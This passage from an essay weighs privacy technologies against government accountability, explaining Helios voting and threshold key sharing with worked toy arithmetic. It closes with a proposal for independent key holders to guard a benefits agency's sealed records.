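Designing cryptography for the weak is difficult because a cipher works just as well for a minister as for a dissident, and the minister has more engineers. Rogaway concedes that dividing uses into good and bad can be too subjective to be meaningful, and that researchers often can't foresee how others will use their work. In *Cryptography and Collective Power*, Rosenbloom extends Rogaway's argument to grassroots movements and finds that cryptography has hindered organisers as well as helped them. Only a rule about who may use the tool, and for what, can favour the weaker side. For instance, a law could let claimants encrypt whatever they like but require the benefits agency to give outsiders a key to its records.

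Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, used to be closer to Brin's view. *Vitalik Buterin on privacy*, on moera-blog, reproduces a passage in which he recalls thinking that in a well-run society it would probably be best if everyone saw everything. He saw privacy tools as useful mainly for getting around silly regulations and for making sure the government wasn't the only one watching. By April 2025, when he published *Why I support privacy*, he had changed his mind. According to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, he now argues that privacy protects freedom and social order, that it helps science by letting people share data safely, and that AI makes the need for it more urgent.

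In a second essay that year, Buterin called for every level of a computer system, from the chips to the applications, to be open and verifiable. Together, the two essays' proposals would keep people's data secret while letting anyone check the machines that process it.

This works better for the benefits agency's fraud model than for the manager who set the threshold, because her reasons were never in the system. Also, unlike blockchain users, who can leave if they dislike what they find, a claimant can't take her claim to a different state.

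### Whoever runs the machines

Michael Veale, whose *Denied by Design* warns about platforms that encrypt their own workings, concluded from the contact-tracing apps of 2020 that whoever controls the devices can steer what millions of people do without seeing any of their data. He had helped to design a protocol in which phones, rather than a central server, worked out who had been near an infected person. Apple and Google built a similar method into their phones' operating systems, but wouldn't let apps that collected contacts centrally use it. In June, Britain abandoned the centralised app it had been building. The privacy protection was good, but two companies had settled how elected governments could trace an epidemic.

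The same worry applies to secure enclaves, which depend on a few chipmakers and cloud companies. An agency that relied on one of these companies might be unable to open its own archive if the company changed its terms.

But Apple and Google controlled the phones before they added any privacy protection. If they had given the British government what it wanted, they would have kept that control, and the state would have gained a record of who had met whom. Veale's argument therefore supports public control over infrastructure more than it supports giving up PETs. The benefits agency's contracts should at least let it move its records and keys to another supplier.

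### Choices that citizens can judge

Brin, Rogaway, Buterin and Veale mostly discuss who can see or control information. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk asks what ordinary people can do with an explanation, and thinks the usual kinds of explanation leave them dependent on somebody else.

One kind of explanation tells a person what she would have to change to get a different result. This helps her, but it also gives the state power over how she lives. Pamuk's example is the "Catch and Revoke" policy, announced in March 2025, under which the US State Department uses AI to look for support for terrorist groups in foreign students' social-media posts. The press reported 1,400 visa revocations in the first six weeks. If the department told a student which phrases led it to revoke her visa, other students would learn to censor themselves without anyone having had to defend the policy.

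Another kind of disclosure covers the model's technical details. Most people can't interpret these, so they depend on experts, who are often the contractors that built the system. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, officials were unusually open about a tool that estimates the risk of harm to children. They published much of their data and methods and commissioned outside evaluations. Researchers still disagreed about whether the tool was biased against Black or poor families, and according to Pamuk, the officials never explained in a public forum what trade-offs they had made.

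Pamuk wants officials to give a "system-level justification" instead. They would have to explain why they set the system up, what they told it to optimise, how well it does so, and who gains and loses. Voters could then judge the system by political standards, as they judge a budget, and not only by legal ones.

Pamuk's best example is from Britain, where the pandemic forced the government to cancel A-level exams in 2020. An algorithm instead assigned grades using each school's past results and its teachers' ranking of their students. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. Pamuk argues the algorithm broke no law. But the government explained that it had wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep to past averages, so people could connect the results to choices particular officials had made. After public protests,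 the head of the exams regulator and the most senior civil servant at the education department resigned.

But the students had advantages that benefits claimants lack. They all got their grades on the same morning and could compare them with their teachers' predictions. The 5,000 claimants flagged by the hypothetical agency would receive letters on different days and might never meet. Most voters might also be content with a system that treats claimants harshly. Such a minority needs legal standards that the majority can't easily change, and each claimant needs an explanation of her own case.

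A justification is also an institution's own account of itself, and Robodebt showed that such accounts can be badly wrong. Pamuk accepts that her proposal needs an engaged public and effective ways to punish officials. It also needs evidence, such as internal papers in a sealed archive that a court can compare with what the minister said in public.

### Secret votes and a public count

Verifiable elections already combine secret inputs with a result that anyone can check. Helios, an online voting system that universities and associations use, works like this:

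1. Several trustees each choose a secret number and publish a code computed from it. Together the codes make one public key.
2. Each voter's browser encrypts her vote with that key and posts it on a public list. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that she has voted 0 or 1, so that nobody can cast 100 votes at once.
3. Anyone can multiply the encrypted votes together, which gives an encryption of the total.
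4. The trustees decrypt the total, and each proves that he used the right secret. They never decrypt a single vote.

A toy version uses the same arithmetic as the phone-number example, dividing by 23 and keeping the remainder. Three trustees each choose a secret, here 3, 4 and 2, and publish 2³ = 8, 2⁴ = 16 and 2² = 4. The product is 512, which leaves a remainder of 6, and this is the public key. The matching private key is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9, but no trustee learns it.

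A voter picks a random number r and posts two numbers, 2^r and 2^vote × 6^r.

| Voter | Vote | r | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes (1) | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| B | Yes (1) | 3 | 8 | 18 |
| C | No (0) | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| Product of all three | | | 6 | 18 |

To decrypt the total, each trustee raises the 6 in the bottom row to the power of his secret. The results are 9, 8 and 13, and their product leaves a remainder of 16. Dividing 18 by 16 gives 4 in this arithmetic, because 4 × 16 = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18. Since 4 is 2², two people voted yes.

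Corrupt trustees can't announce a false total undetected, because anybody can redo the multiplication and check the proofs. But if enough of them cooperate, they can secretly decrypt individual votes, so the secrecy of the ballot depends on how a small group behaves. Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira stress this difference in *REACTIVE*. Each voter also has to trust her own device, and somebody must check that the organiser hasn't added votes for people who stayed away.

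The benefits agency could treat each claim as a vote, with 1 for a flag and 0 for no flag. Anyone could then compute the encrypted total for a large district, and the trustees would decrypt only that total. Pamuk's worry about experts matters less here than in Allegheny County, because a count has one right answer. Few people can check the mathematics, but a single honest mathematician can expose a false count, though mathematicians can't settle whether the flag rate is fair.

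### The election that nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the professional body for cryptographers, held its 2025 election on Helios. Gutmann (2025) reproduced the association's announcement from that November in a mailing-list post, *When your security is too secure*. Three trustees each held part of the key, and decryption needed all three parts so that no two trustees could collude. One trustee had "irretrievably lost" his part, so nobody could learn the result. In the toy example, if the third trustee forgets his secret 2, nobody can supply the 13 needed to decrypt the total.

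The association started a new election at once. heise online's *WTF* remarked that the cryptographers had apparently feared collusion much more than locking themselves out. According to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025), the trustee resigned, and the association said it would switch to a system that needs only two of the three keys.

The usual way to build such a threshold key uses the fact that two points determine a line. Suppose the secret is 7. Someone draws the line 7 + 3x and gives the three holders its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two holders can draw the line and read off the 7 at x = 0. One holder alone learns nothing about the secret, because a line through her point can have any height at x = 0. Using a parabola instead of a line makes all three holders necessary. Real systems do this arithmetic with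 remainders too, and the holders can create the secret jointly so that nobody ever sees all of it.

Benaloh and colleagues describe a simpler method for three trustees sitting around a table. Each gives a copy of his key to the person on his left, so any two of them together have all three keys.

The trustees also need protection from one another while they create the key. In the Helios example, a dishonest third trustee could wait until the others had published their codes, 8 and 16, whose product leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. If she then publishes 6, the combined public key is 13 × 6 = 78, which leaves 9. Because 2⁵ also leaves 9, she knows the private key is 5 and can decrypt everything alone. Helios prevents this by making each trustee prove that she knows the secret behind her code. Benaloh and colleagues found that a published threshold protocol for elections lacked such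 a safeguard and was insecure if most trustees were dishonest.

### How many keys, and how many holders?

Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of losing her key and, separately, a 10% chance of giving in to someone who wants the file opened improperly. If all three keys are needed to open the file, it is lost when anybody loses a key, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. If any two of the three keys are enough, the file is lost only when at least two holders lose their keys, which has a probability of 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or 0.7%. The same method gives the other figures in the table.

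| Keys needed | Chance that nobody can open the file | Chance that someone opens it improperly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 3 of 3 | 14.3% | 0.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.02% | 0.3% |

On these assumptions, the IACR's switch to two keys out of three makes another lost election about 20 times less likely but makes collusion 28 times more likely. Requiring three keys out of five makes both less likely than requiring two out of three. Adding more holders helps further only if the new ones are as careful and as hard to intimidate as the first.

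These figures suit an election that lasts a month. An archive of officials' messages may have to last 20 years. If each holder has a 5% chance of losing her key in any one year, she has a 64% chance of losing it by the end. A three-of-five archive would then have a 75% chance of being unreadable. If someone checked the keys every year and replaced the lost ones, the chance would be about 2%.

The holders can replace their shares without revealing the secret by adding a second line that has height 0 at x = 0, such as 5x. The shares 10, 13 and 16 become 15, 23 and 31, and the new line still starts at 7. A thief who combines an old share with a new one gets the wrong secret. Refreshing the shares every year therefore also defeats someone who steals them one at a time, provided the holders delete the old ones.

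### When one government appoints every holder

The table assumes that the holders fail independently. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that the government wants to open the files improperly, and that the holders it has appointed would obey. If it has appointed all five, the chance of improper opening is 10%, the same as with a single holder. The chance is no lower if it has appointed only three, because three keys are enough to open the files.

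If the government appoints two and the other three are independent, the chance falls to 2.8%. A corrupt government still needs at least one of the other three to give in, which has a probability of 27%. If the government is honest, an outsider would need all three to give in, which has a probability of 0.1%.

A government may also want to keep a file closed. If opening it takes three of five keys, three loyal holders could defeat an inquiry by saying they had lost theirs. No single body should therefore appoint enough holders to open the file or to block its opening. In this scheme, that limit is two holders.

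Separate appointments don't guarantee independence, though. Benaloh and colleagues looked at how real elections choose their trustees and found little independence. In Franklin County, Idaho, in 2022, the trustees were ordinary citizens who used devices with software already installed. The election administrator kept the devices in a safe, with backup copies of the keys beside them. Swiss Post keeps its four keys on four operating systems, but the teams in charge all seem to work under its authority. The Swiss cantons hold further keys, which may provide more independence.

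A university election in Belgium went further. Its trustees used laptops without hard drives or network connections, and outside experts oversaw a program short enough to read on the spot. Even there, the trustees made spare copies of their secret keys. Organisers everywhere have a reason to want their own copies, because the public will blame them if a volunteer loses a key, and the IACR's embarrassment must have strengthened that reason.

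Benaloh and colleagues suggest replacing the human trustees with secure enclaves on machines from different manufacturers. The enclaves would decrypt whatever the administrator asked them to, but would log each decryption and sign the log, so that outsiders could later check for extra ones. This improves on a trustee who presses a button without knowing what it does. But the log reveals abuse only afterwards, and someone with access to the machines may be able to break into the enclaves. All three authors work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft sells computing in enclaves. For a government archive, enclaves make more sense as a tool for human holders than as a replacement for them, because a court can ask a person why she used her key.

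### Who sees what at the benefits agency

The benefits agency could seal its sensitive records so that opening them requires any three of five keys. The courts, a parliamentary committee chaired by the opposition, the state auditor, the data-protection regulator and a claimants' association could each appoint one key holder. The agency would appoint none. Even if the government chose both the auditor and the regulator, it would control only two of the three keys needed.

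A judge should decide whether a file is opened, because a judge can hear both sides and the agency can appeal the decision. The five unelected key holders would check only that the order is genuine, names particular files, and appears in a public log. If they also weighed the merits, they would be acting as a second court.

The timing of disclosure also matters. *Security without Dystopia* lists time windows among its tools for controlling information. One kind gives access to current data and seals older records, while another delays access to sensitive material but allows scrutiny later. Delayed access suits the fraud model's threshold, which the agency can publish once it has replaced the model.

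If the agency refuses to open a record already in the archive, three holders can open it anyway. For anything the agency never deposited, the arrangement in the table depends on courts presuming that the missing evidence was unfavourable to the agency. Some people who did cheat will keep their money as a result, but without that presumption the agency would have a reason to lose inconvenient files.

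| Item | Who sees it | When | Who can order it opened | If the agency refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That the model exists, its legal basis and the kinds of data it uses | Everyone | Before first use | No order needed | Decisions based on the model have no legal effect |
| Why the agency uses the model, what it optimises, who set the threshold and who gains or loses | Everyone | Before first use, after each major change and once a year | Parliamentary committee | The minister must answer in public, and parliament can suspend the model |
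| Flag and error rates by group | The auditor sees exact figures; the public sees figures that protect small groups | Once a year | Auditor | The auditor reports the refusal to parliament and can ask a court to suspend the model |
| A claimant's own file and the reasons for her flag | The claimant and anyone she chooses | With the decision letter | Tribunal | Her payments continue, and the tribunal presumes she is right |
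| Other claimants' files | The auditor's approved program; a judge, if a case depends on them | During an audit or a case | Court, for named files with identities removed | The archive's holders open the sealed copies for the court |
| The exact rule, threshold and weights | The auditor and the courts; later the public | At any time for the auditor and the courts; after the model's retirement for the public | Court | The holders open the sealed copy; if there is none, the court presumes the rule was unlawful |
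| The contractor's code and training data | The auditor and experts bound to confidentiality | At any time during the contract and for some years afterwards | Auditor or court | The agency stops paying the contractor and stops using the model |
| Officials' messages and AI conversations about the model | Nobody at first; a court or inquiry if it shows good reason; later the public | After a fixed delay, or earlier by order | Court or statutory inquiry | The holders open the archive; if a record is missing without a good explanation, the court assumes the worst |
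| The log of every opening | Everyone sees the date, the authority and the number of files; the people concerned learn more | The next day for the public; once it can't harm an investigation for the people concerned | No order needed | The holders refuse to use their keys for any opening that isn't in the log |
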